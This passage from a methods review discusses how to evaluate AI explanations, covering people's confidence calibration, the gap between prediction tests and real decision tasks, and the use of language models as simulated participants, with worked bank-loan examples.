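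*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found a similar problem when people read a language model's answer with its explanation and judged how likely the answer was to be correct. Their judgements matched the answers' accuracy much less well than the model's own confidence scores did. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. The model's scores helped identify which answers were likely to be wrong, but its standard explanations didn't convey this to readers.

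These two studies are good evidence that people trust wrong answers too easily, but not that people misjudge how well they can predict a model. The two kinds of confidence can even move in opposite directions. If an explanation showed the clerk that the loan model relies on postcodes, the clerk should become more confident about predicting its decisions and less confident that the decisions are right. Researchers should therefore specify which kind they mean when they ask participants how confident they are.

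### When ratings and accuracy rise together

Confidence doesn't always rise more than accuracy. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 199 crowdworkers to one of five ways of learning about a university admissions algorithm. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm used. The other four groups saw applicants with the algorithm's decisions. Two of these groups could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while the other two could only browse. One group of each kind also saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

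Participants answered 12 questions about the algorithm and rated their understanding and trust from 1 to 7. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes to keep people from relying on their existing beliefs about admissions, and asked how increasing each one would affect the decision. The table shows averages calculated from their results, with significant differences from the control group in bold.

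| What people saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes (control) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Applicants to browse | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Applicants to browse, with bar chart | **6.0** | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Applicants to change | **6.9** | **5.3** | 4.7 |
| Applicants to change, with bar chart | **7.5** | **5.4** | 4.5 |

People who could change an applicant's details scored higher and felt they understood more. The bar chart raised scores by 0.6 to 0.8 correct answers but barely changed self-rated understanding, so people learned something without feeling that they had. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was, or that it was tiring to read. They report a larger difference in scores, 1.09 answers, apparently because their baseline includes the control group. None of the interfaces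 significantly changed trust.

People took 5 to 7 minutes longer with the interactive interfaces than in the control condition. Cheng and colleagues describe this as time spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz, so participants may have been able to enter an applicant's details during the quiz and read off the decision. If so, part of the gain came from using the tool rather than from having learned how the algorithm works.

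In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a chat system, ratings and correct choices also rose together, while neither changed much for people who studied alone. In both studies, people could check their ideas by changing an applicant's details or asking a question, which may have helped them learn and kept their confidence realistic. Being able to check ideas can't be enough by itself, since Chromik and colleagues' participants could also try out imaginary applicants.

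Even when average ratings and average test scores both rise, the people who give the highest ratings may not be the ones who score highest. Hase and Bansal found no relationship between students' ratings and their accuracy, although their data could not rule one out. To use ratings in place of a test, a researcher would need to show that people who give higher ratings also tend to score higher, including among people who understand little.

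Ratings may still be useful as a measure of how much people value explanations. Kim and colleagues' participants preferred a model with explanations and switched to one without only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, so they clearly valued explanations. But a bank whose clerks gave up that much accuracy would want to know whether the explanations helped them or only gave them the feeling of understanding.

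Low confidence can be a problem too. A clerk who understands the model but doubts their own understanding may not tell an applicant what would change the decision. The people who saw Cheng and colleagues' bar chart may have been in this position.

### Measuring calibration

A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions they make with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers ask after every prediction, "How likely is it that your prediction is correct?" When the model has two possible outputs, answers should run from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain), because anyone less than 50% confident should switch to the other output.

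The studies by Chromik and colleagues and by Hong and Roth measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 instead. These ratings show that confidence rose, but not that it was too high, because nobody knows what accuracy should go with a rating of 4. If 1 meant 50% and 5 meant 100%, Hong and Roth's averages would correspond to about 78% and 92% confidence, compared with accuracies of 61% and 63%. Participants may not have interpreted the scale that way, though.

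Suppose the bank collects 100 predictions without the chart and 100 with it, and sorts them by how confident the clerks were.

| Average confidence | Correct without the chart | Correct with the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 of 50 (58%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 80% | 21 of 30 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| 95% | 15 of 20 (75%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| All predictions | 65 of 100 | 67 of 100 |

The simplest measure is:

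overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

Without the chart, average confidence is (50 × 60 + 30 × 80 + 20 × 95) ÷ 100 = 73% and accuracy is 65%, so overconfidence is 8 points. With the chart, average confidence is 83.5% and accuracy is 67%, so overconfidence is 16.5 points. The chart raised accuracy by 2 points and confidence by 10.5, so overconfidence roughly doubled.

Averages can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a clerk makes half of their predictions with 60% confidence and half with 100% confidence, and gets 80% of each half right. Overconfidence is zero, although the clerk's confidence is wrong by 20 points every time. The expected calibration error avoids this by ignoring the direction of each gap:

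expected calibration error = sum over all rows of (share of predictions in the row × size of the gap between confidence and accuracy)

This clerk's error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. For the predictions in the table, it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points without the chart and 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 27 = 16.5 points with it. These equal the overconfidence figures because confidence was never below accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* applies the same measure to people's confidence that the language model's answer is correct, rather than to their predictions of what the model will do.

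Chance adds to the calibration error. With only 20 predictions in a confidence range, the observed accuracy can easily be 10 points too high or too low, and these errors don't cancel out because the formula ignores their direction. Even perfectly calibrated clerks would have an error above zero, and it would tend to be larger in a smaller study. Researchers should therefore compare groups with similar numbers of predictions and use the same confidence ranges for both. They can compute the confidence intervals with a block bootstrap.

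A study can also check whether people are more confident when they are right. In the table, the clerks' average confidence without the chart was 74.5% on correct predictions and 70.1% on wrong ones, a difference of 4.4 points. With the chart, the averages were 84.0% and 82.4%, a difference of only 1.6 points, so a supervisor could no longer tell much from a clerk's confidence about whether a prediction was right.

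### When to ask for ratings

Confidence ratings for individual predictions show whether people know which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers also need participants to rate their overall understanding, and the timing of that rating matters. In Chromik and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated their understanding at 4.75 on average before the test and 3.64 after seeing their results. A paper with only one of these ratings could therefore report that users were confident or doubtful, depending on when they gave it.

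A sensible order is:

1. After studying the examples, with or without explanations, participants rate how well they understand the model.
2. They take the prediction test and give their confidence after each prediction.
3. Before seeing any results, they rate their understanding again and estimate how many predictions they got right.
4. If the study includes feedback, they see their results and give a final rating.

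The first rating is closest to what an ordinary user would feel, because banks rarely test clerks after showing them a chart. The second shows whether trying to use the knowledge made people more realistic. If ratings fall only at the fourth step, as they did for the crowdworkers, people couldn't tell they were doing badly until someone told them.

The estimate in the third step is useful because it uses the same units as the score. If a clerk expects 14 correct predictions out of 16 and gets 10, the clerk has overestimated by 4 predictions, or 25 percentage points. A satisfaction scale also belongs in the third step.

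The group without explanations should answer the same questions, such as "How well do you understand how the model makes its decisions?" In Hong and Roth's study, such a group would have shown how much of the 1.17-point rise in confidence came from answering the questions a second time.

Asking participants to rate their understanding before the test may affect the results. Someone who has just claimed to understand the model may try harder, or may give another high rating afterwards to be consistent. If the sample is large enough, researchers can leave out the first rating for a random half of each group and check whether the later ratings and scores differ.

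## Whether results on prediction tests carry over to real decisions

A prediction test scores only how well people predict a model's output. A clerk who can predict that a loan model will refuse an applicant still has to decide whether to refuse her. Researchers who use a prediction test as a proxy task assume that explanations that improve people's predictions will also help them make good decisions, including overruling the model when it is wrong.

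In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues gave people nearly the same explanations in a prediction test and in a decision task to test whether results from the first carry over to the second.

### Judging how much fat is on a plate

Both experiments used 24 photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right about 18 meals and wrong about 6. For half of the meals, the explanation was four photos of plates that the AI classed as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized. A careful reader could often spot the AI's mistakes in these explanations, such as when it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

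In the prediction test, 183 crowdworkers saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 crowdworkers judged the fat content themselves without seeing the true figure. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Example photos | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction test** | | |
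| Correct predictions, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this version of the AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version of the AI | 37% | 63% |

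In the prediction test, people preferred the AI with example photos and trusted it more, but in the decision task they preferred and trusted the AI with ingredient lists more. The differences in trust are small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points, but both are statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and report the same pattern of significant results. Researchers therefore shouldn't use ratings from a prediction test to choose an explanation for people who will make decisions.

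The evidence about performance is weaker. Since the AI was right about 75% of the meals, overall accuracy in the decision task was about 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63 = 74% with example photos and 0.75 × 81 + 0.25 × 48 = 73% with ingredient lists. Neither type of explanation was clearly better overall in either task, so the prediction test did not favor the wrong one. To show that a prediction test can do so, a study would need to find an explanation that leads to better predictions than another but worse decisions.

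Results on the two tasks differed only for the meals the AI got wrong. On those meals, people's decisions were correct 15 percentage points more often with example photos (p = .01), while their predictions were about equally accurate with either explanation. Each of the 65 people saw only three such meals per type of explanation. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 4 to 26 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be modest.

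The prediction test was also weak. Participants could see the true fat content, so anyone who always expected the AI to be right would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 64%. They were right about roughly 72% of the AI's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which would give only 56% on a test balanced the way Hase and Bansal recommend. There was no group without explanations, so the experiment can't measure how explanations affected predictions. A better prediction test might have detected the advantage of the example photos.

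The decision task did have such groups. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with both answers and explanations. Buçinca and colleagues report the gain from adding explanations as significant (p = .02), but their test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, as in the bank's sample-size calculation, the p-value would be about .12. Even with explanations, people did no better than they would have by copying the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

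### Attention, effort and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much attention people pay to the explanation. In a prediction test, people have to study it because they have little other information. In a decision task, they can accept the AI's answer and skip the explanation, and people tend to avoid mental effort.

In the prediction test, participants rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the photos (2.94 compared with 2.79 out of 5), and 61% said the lists took more thought. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who had to read both preferred the easier one. They suspect that people in the decision task found the lists too demanding to check and relied on the AI's answer instead. People may also have taken the difficulty of the lists as a sign that the AI was competent.

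This account fits the finding that people followed more wrong answers when they saw ingredient lists. But Buçinca and colleagues did not measure mental effort or attention in the decision task, so they can't show that people skipped the lists. Future studies could hide each explanation behind a button and record how often people open it and for how long.

The experiments also differed in ways that could have affected the ratings. The explanations stated the AI's answer only in the decision task. Participants earned $5 in the decision task and $2 in the prediction test, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

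Buçinca and colleagues then had 11 people do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example photos, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. Their preferences resembled those in the prediction test, even though they were doing the decision task. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people pay more attention to them, as a prediction test does.

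In the online decision task, 37% of participants preferred example photos. If the same were true of people like the 11 who thought aloud, and thinking aloud made no difference, eight or more of the 11 would prefer example photos only about 2% of the time. But the 11 were mostly graduate students in their twenties, tested in a lab, so they may have already differed from the crowdworkers. To isolate the effect of thinking aloud, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to think aloud or work in silence.

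Thinking aloud showed how people used the explanations. With photos, one participant often judged the meal first and then used the AI's answer as confirmation. With ingredient lists, people tended to evaluate the explanation before deciding. Many said photos made the AI's errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with its wrong answers more often when they saw photos, the opposite of the online result. Eleven people are too few to establish which pattern is typical. Researchers who want this kind of detail should have separate participants think aloud and leave those participants' scores out of the main results.

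### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report an experiment in which an explanation clearly helped people predict a model's output but did not help them use the model well. Their four preregistered experiments had 3,800 participants, who estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

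The model predicted an apartment's price by adding an amount for each feature, for example $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these amounts (a transparent model), while others saw only the predicted price (an opaque model). The model used either two features or eight. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature versions predicted the same price, so that differences between groups would come from how they presented the model.

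In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to one of these four presentations or to a group with no model. For each of 12 apartments, those with a model guessed its prediction (the prediction test), saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves (the decision task).

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who could predict the model? | Distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction | People with the transparent two-feature model came closest (p < .001) |
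| Who followed it on ordinary apartments? | Distance between a person's price estimate and the model's prediction | No significant difference between the transparent two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature model (p = .5) |
| Who caught its mistake? | The same distance, for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms | People with transparent models stayed closer to the inflated price (p = .003) |

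On ordinary apartments, following the model was right because its predictions were more accurate than people's own estimates. People did better with a model than without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people without a model gave the most accurate estimates.

A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people with the transparent eight-feature model did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. This analysis was not part of the registered plan, but it suggests that showing people how a model works can overwhelm them if there is too much to read.

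Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why transparency made errors harder to catch. People busy with the model's numbers may have overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. They may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, which pulled their later estimate of the price toward that guess. People with an opaque model often assumed that it would allow for the unusual layout, so they guessed too low a prediction. That mistaken belief may have led them to a more sensible price.

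In the third experiment, people estimated all 12 prices before they learned that there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the model:

weight of advice = distance between first and final estimate ÷ distance between first estimate and model's prediction

Suppose someone first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,100,000 and settles on $1,000,000. They moved $100,000 of the $200,000 towards the prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Using a transparent model with few features did not significantly change this measure, and people with transparent models no longer did worse on the unusual apartments. Making their own estimate first may have led them to look more closely at each apartment.

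The fourth experiment dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. Half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with a transparent model again stayed closer to its inflated prices (p < .001 for both unusual apartments). With the warning, the difference was no longer significant. The guessing step therefore can't be the only cause of the difference, and the more likely explanation is that people overlooked the unusual combination.

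In these experiments, unlike in Buçinca and colleagues' study, one presentation led to the best predictions of the model's output without improving decisions. The prediction result is less impressive than it looks, since people could calculate the two-feature model's output from the numbers on the screen. The findings about errors also come from only one or two unusual apartments per experiment, most of them invented. With a different model or professional users, transparency might help people catch the model's mistakes.

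### The defense of prediction tests

A decision score can't isolate how well a person understands the model, because decisions also depend on skill at the task, effort and willingness to take advice. An experienced loan officer who ignores the model may make excellent decisions, and a new clerk who copies it will do exactly as well as the model does, whether or not either of them understands it.

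Baer and colleagues chose a prediction test for this reason. They describe earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds or architectural styles with an AI's help. The explanations may have lowered trust in the AI rather than understanding of it, and the accuracy of the person and AI together doesn't show which happened. They also note that theories of explanation usually hold that understanding comes before appropriate reliance. If that order is right, a prediction test can show whether understanding or reliance failed. Clerks who predict the model well but follow its mistakes need help noticing unusual cases, while clerks who can't predict it need a better explanation.

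Understanding a model can also help with tasks other than the decision being tested. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by reading the model's numbers and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Transparency helped the researchers find this weakness because they were looking for it, whereas their participants were trying to price one apartment after another. Some jobs also consist of predicting a model's output, as when a clerk tells an applicant what would change the outcome.

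*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) takes the opposite position, that an explanation's value is how much it can improve a decision. By this standard, an explanation that makes a model easy to predict but changes no decision has no value. The paper reanalyzed two studies of people working with an AI. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, most explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people could work out themselves. All three types of explanation improved decisions when the task was to spot deceptive texts.

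That standard is reasonable for a tool meant to improve decisions, but it would undervalue a chart that lets a clerk answer an applicant's questions.

### Matching the criteria to the use

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, propose choosing evaluation criteria by what people will use the explanation for. They asked 35 explainable AI experts and 32 crowdworkers with investment experience to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 qualities of an explanation are for different uses. These uses included supporting decisions, improving a model and auditing it, for example to check that it complies with the law.

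| Quality | Average importance for decision support | Average importance for auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Is open about the explanation's own limits | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Is faithful to the model | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Is easy to understand | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Covers everything the model uses, or applies to many outputs | 3.34 | 4.28 |

A forward test favors explanations that apply to many outputs, a quality people considered much more important for auditing than for decisions. It doesn't measure whether people can tell when the model is uncertain, the quality they rated highest for decision support. Liao and colleagues suggest testing directly whether people can tell. The bank could show clerks the chart and ask how likely the model is to be wrong about this applicant, then compare their answers with the model's actual errors.

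The ratings deserve less weight than the general approach. They are 67 people's opinions about imagined situations, and participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study changed their preferences when the task changed. The experts and crowdworkers also disagreed on some points. For decision support, experts ranked an explanation's ability to answer follow-up questions first, while crowdworkers ranked it seventh.

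### Which task to run

The task should match the claim. If the bank wants to claim that the chart improves lending decisions, it needs a test in which participants make lending decisions, even if the chart has done well on a prediction test.

To support the claim that people decide better because they understand the model, a study needs both a prediction task and a decision task, with the same explanations and a comparison group in each. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) could serve as a template. It combines forward and counterfactual tests with a test of whether the judge distrusts the model on inputs unlike those it was built for, and it includes a placebo control to help explain the results.

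Running a prediction test first and dropping the explanations that fail can save money, but it could eliminate an explanation that would have helped people decide. Buçinca and colleagues' example photos had no advantage on predictions, yet they helped people catch the AI's errors. If the explanation is meant only to improve decisions and the budget covers one study, that study should use a decision task.

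The two tasks can interfere with each other when the same people do both. Guessing the model's output may anchor their decision. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had seen the transparent two-feature model began to use its numbers in their own first estimates, before they saw its prediction for that apartment. Using separate groups avoids both problems. If the bank has too few clerks for separate groups, the clerks should make their decisions first and then take the prediction test on new applications.

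### Designing a decision task that includes the AI's errors

The bank should start by having a few clerks decide on applications without seeing explanations, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends. If the clerks already know everything the chart shows, it can't improve their decisions. The bank should use applications where it knows whether the borrower repaid, which limits the choice to loans it granted.

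The main study needs a group that sees the model's output without the explanation, and preferably another that works without the model. A study with few participants can instead show each person the output first and the explanation later. *Engaging with AI* (2025) had people choose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's recommendation, and finally with an explanation.

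*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used the same order with 27 people solving logic puzzles. Their accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer and leveled off when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

Revealing help in stages has drawbacks, though. Answering first can itself improve decisions, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment suggests, and people who have already answered twice may not want to change their minds again. If clerks will normally see the model's output and the chart together, the main study should present them together.

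A decision task also has to include enough of the model's errors, because a clerk can succeed on correct outputs by copying the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 8 of 32 applications, and clerks without the chart decide correctly on 48% of those 8. The bank would need about 29 clerks per group to detect a rise to 63%, which matches the difference in Buçinca and colleagues' study, and about 264 per group to detect a rise to 53%. Both estimates use the same formula and within-person correlation as before. They are too low if people differ more in how readily they follow advice than in how well they predict a model, which may be the case.

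Researchers should report accuracy separately for the model's correct and wrong outputs, since the overall score depends on how often the model is wrong:

overall accuracy = share of outputs that are right × accuracy on those + share that are wrong × accuracy on those

The table applies this formula to Buçinca and colleagues' results, assuming that people would behave the same way with a better or worse AI.

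| How often the AI is right | Overall accuracy with example photos | Overall accuracy with ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| 75% | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 77.3% | 79.4% |

The photos have the better overall score only if the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. That figure is uncertain because the lists' 3-point advantage on correct answers was not significant. Still, a study with many more errors than the real system makes could lead the bank to choose the wrong explanation. The bank can include extra errors to get a more precise estimate, then recalculate the overall score using the model's real error rate. But clerks who see many mistakes may trust the model less than they would at work.

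Separate figures for the AI's correct and wrong answers also show whether an explanation helps people tell the two apart or just makes them trust the AI less. With example photos, people followed the AI on 78% of its correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones, a gap of 41 points. With ingredient lists, they followed it on 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. An explanation that only made people distrust the AI would lower both percentages without widening the gap.

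The test should use errors the model really makes. The photos gave people a fair chance of noticing that churros were not sweet potato fries, but a loan model's errors may not be visible in the chart. Invented errors that are easy to spot would make the chart look more useful than it is. The bank should also spread the errors across the test and vary which applications they fall on. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their unusual apartments last because people trust a model less once they have seen it fail.

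Participants need to know that the AI can be wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 clinicians on simulated trauma cases with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told the clinicians that the AI could make mistakes but not how often, to avoid biasing them. Withholding the error rate suits a study of how people respond to a new system, but participants who will know the rate at work should also know it in the study.

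A decision task can be as artificial as a prediction test. Lai and colleagues list studies in which people estimated how many jelly beans were in a picture or decided whether someone earned more than $50,000. They recommend considering how risky a decision is, how much expertise it takes and how subjective it is before applying results elsewhere. Crowdworkers who judge photos of meals lose nothing if they are wrong. A bank that wants to know how its clerks will use the chart should test them on loan applications and give them as much time as they have at work.

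## Using language models in place of human participants

A language model can also take a prediction test. A language model used this way is called an LLM simulator. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the task, lists some loan applications with the loan model's decisions and explanations, and asks the language model to predict the decision on a new application. The researcher then runs the same prompt without the explanations to get a baseline, and calculates the explanation effect as they would for clerks.

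Researchers use language models as simulators, in place of human participants, mainly because they cost less and can make many more predictions. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students for five explanation methods. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues collected about 60,000 predictions from one simulator for each of several methods. Other researchers can rerun the test with the same model and prompts. A simulator also retains nothing between prompts, so it can take the test in every condition without the carryover effects that complicate studies of people.

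### From trained predictors to prompted language models

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, the first general version of this idea, which used a small machine learning model instead of a language model. The model starts with no knowledge of the subject and learns to answer the questions a participant would get, using only examples with the right answers. Researchers can run it on many explanation methods and then test the most promising ones on people. The team meant SimEvals to inform human studies, not replace them.

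*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the simulator in a forward test of two small language models. The test consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Most of the questions have no objectively right answer, so a simulator can't score well just by knowing the subject. For each new question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar earlier questions with the tested model's answers and explanations, but no explanation for the new question.

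GPT-4 had to predict how likely the model was to answer yes. Mills and colleagues scored the prediction with a measure called KL divergence:

error = *y* × ln(*y* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *y*) × ln((1 − *y*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

Here *y* is the model's probability of answering yes and *p* is the prediction. If the model's probability is 80% and the simulator predicts 60%, the error is 0.09. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 for the second. With four types of explanation, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. A simple statistical model that used no explanations did almost as well as GPT-4, with errors of 0.11 and 0.09.

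A result like this could mean that the explanations were useless or that GPT-4 couldn't use them. Mills and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4 explanations that the researchers knew were correct, and its predictions improved. That makes it more likely that the other explanations were useless.

ConSim (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM simulator to test concept-based explanations. These explanations list the ideas a model appears to have learned, such as "dentistry, teeth", and how strongly each counts for or against an output. The simulator is given 20 texts to learn from and then predicts the model's output for 20 more. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the model gets about half of the texts wrong.

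### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Poché and colleagues (2026) repeated ConSim's experiments with different models and more datasets, and found a broadly similar ranking of methods. They also tested LIME and written rationales. The datasets included film reviews, news stories and short biographies from which the model had to name the person's occupation.

The main simulator was Qwen-3.5-9B. Concept-based explanations and LIME improved its predictions significantly, but the gains were small compared with how much scores varied between datasets and samples. Two other simulators, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, gave similar results, but a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern.

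The simulators already did well without any information about the model. When Poché and colleagues gave them only a description of the task and the names of the classes, their accuracy was above 70% on several datasets. On balanced items, accuracy is:

accuracy = 0.5 × agreement on the model's correct outputs + 0.5 × agreement on its errors

A simulator that always gives the true answer agrees with every correct output and no errors, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50%. To score 70%, it also has to match some of the errors:

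0.7 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × agreement on errors, so agreement on errors = 0.4

The simulator must therefore match at least 40% of the model's errors. If it matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it must match 50% of the errors. It can do this without knowing anything about the model if both misread the same texts, such as sarcastic reviews. Balancing the items doesn't help against a simulator that tends to share the model's mistakes.

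Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly classified the texts themselves and paid little attention to the explanations. Several other results fit this suspicion:

- On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the true answer almost every time, whatever else was in the prompt.
- One method described the concept for dentists as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified", while another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against the class. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, both methods averaged 71.2%.
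- Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.
- Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its accuracy.

These results could mean that the simulators ignored the explanations or, as Poché and colleagues acknowledge, that the explanations contained little that was useful. A test with explanations known to be correct, like the one in ALMANACS, would help distinguish these possibilities. The simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently.

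### A second shortcut when class names are hidden

In one version of its test, ConSim replaces the class names in the prompt, such as "dentist" and "surgeon", with labels like "Class_0" and "Class_1", so the simulator can't answer just by recognizing a biography of a surgeon. It first has to infer from the examples and explanations which profession each label stands for.

Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can reveal the hidden class names. They invented a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which the only concepts are the class names. It might explain an output by showing that "surgeon" counts strongly towards Class_1. This gives no information about how the model recognizes surgeons, but the simulator can use it to work out what Class_1 means and then classify the biographies itself. The baseline outscored every real method in all the versions of the test with hidden names.

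If the bank hid "approve" and "refuse" in the same way, an explanation that Class_1 goes with "rejection, declined" would raise the simulator's score but teach a clerk nothing about income or missed payments. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms give the same clue.

The result also shows that simulators can use an explanation when it gives them the easiest way to find the answer. When the class names were visible, the easiest way was probably to classify the text themselves.

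Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more of the model's errors in the test.
- Include a baseline that only leaks the labels.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report effect sizes as well as significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

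### Information about the task or about the model

A written explanation can also help a simulator by containing facts about the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation in a counterfactual test. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, saw the passage, a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 such pairs of questions.

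The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
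| An explanation the model wrote after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The feature attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gains for all three models. In one case, GPT-5 mini had to predict how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. It first predicted 1890. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and after reading it, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. But this fact was about the passage, and it would help predict any careful reader's answer.

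To see how much of the gain was of this kind, Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama 3's own answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

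The part of the gain specific to the model may be even smaller than the 5.8-point difference suggests, because that difference compares predictions of different models. Mistral's and Qwen's own reasoning added 18.4 and 22.3 points to predictions of their answers, an average of 20.3. Llama 3's reasoning added 18.2 points for the same two models. On this comparison, a model's own reasoning added only about 2 points more than another model's.

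The results also depend on the method of automation. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, Llama 3's reasoning added 17.9 points instead of 24.0, though it was still the most helpful explanation. Hong and Roth also trained small language models to imitate the three models, with and without their explanations. Reasoning helped here too, but the results for feature attributions had little or no relationship to those from GPT-5 mini.

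Mayne, Kang and colleagues present stronger evidence that language models' explanations contain information about the model itself. In a 2026 summary of their paper *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they describe a counterfactual test of 18 language models with five simulators and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Their measure is the share of the simulator's errors that the explanations remove:

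normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they reduce errors by a third (10 ÷ 30). That is about the largest gain Mayne and colleagues found. All 18 models' explanations helped significantly, although those of the smallest models helped noticeably less.

They then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same original answer. The models' own explanations consistently helped more, even when the other model was stronger. Both explanations supported the same answer, so the advantage can't come from one of them revealing a different answer. This is good evidence that the explanations are faithful to some degree.

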